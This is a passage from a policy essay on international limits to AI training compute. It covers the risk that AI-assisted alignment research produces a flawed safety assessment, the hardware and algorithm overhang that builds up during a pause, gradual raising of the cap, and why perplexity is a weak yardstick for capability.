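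AI-assisted research could even make a wrong decision more likely. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that it could produce a convincing safety assessment with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no model is trying to sabotage the work. Governments could then lift the limit because of a mistaken assessment, whereas if the research had clearly failed, everyone would know that the problem was unsolved.

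Much of this research does not need new frontier models. An H200 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in half an hour. Even 1,601 such runs would total about 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which MIRI would start monitoring a single run. Researchers also have plenty left to learn from existing frontier models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei calling them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

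Some questions are harder to study this way. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when models work on a task for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive, so they worry that alignment research could fall behind capability. A limit would give researchers longer to catch up. But nobody can confirm that a method works at the next level of capability without training a model at that level, so at some point the limit has to allow a cautious trial.

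### Overhang

Chips and algorithms that build up during a limit, the overhang Bostrom warns about, could make the restart abrupt. Developers could then make a much larger jump than they otherwise would have, leaving less time to notice problems. Finke adds that companies would prepare for the restart if they expected the agreement to expire.

The size of the jump depends heavily on what else the agreement restricts. As an illustration, suppose a limit lasts five years and the world's stock of chips would otherwise double every year. Multiplying the growth in chips by the growth in training efficiency gives the increase in what developers could do at the end:

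| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips double every year | Chip stock stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7,776-fold | 243-fold |
| 1.6 times | 336-fold | 10-fold |

Controlling chip production, as the hardwired pause would, makes the overhang 32 times smaller in this example. Slower algorithmic progress makes it about 23 times smaller. With both, five years of unused progress amounts to one tenfold step.

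The overhang objection is weaker as an argument against having any limit, because without one developers would have used the same chips and algorithms as they arrived, and the dangerous system would exist sooner. Overhang is mainly a reason to restrict chips as well as training, and to end the limit gradually.

Regulators could raise the cap in steps, as Finke envisions, and require a new safety case at each one. If they allowed a tenfold increase every six months, a 7,776-fold overhang would take about two years to release. Alignment researchers could use each step to check whether their methods still worked before the next one. But a large stock of idle chips would remain a danger during those two years, because a country that left the agreement could use them all at once.

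Each step in raising the cap also has to account for better algorithms. If training has become ten times as efficient during the limit, raising the cap tenfold lets developers train systems that would once have required a hundred times the original cap.

Perplexity would reflect these gains, but it could miss much else. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In between, post-training and the switch to reasoning models made OpenAI's systems far more capable. Steps based on perplexity alone would have allowed that whole advance without a new safety case.

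Equal steps in perplexity may not be equally safe either. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He adds that smaller improvements will bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible score. Regulators would therefore have to make the steps smaller as perplexity fell, and test each new model for abilities that nobody had predicted.

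They would also need the power to go back a step if a new model failed its tests. This would be much easier if the first model at each level stayed in a monitored facility until the review was over. Once companies had released it or thieves had copied its weights, lowering the cap again would not remove it.
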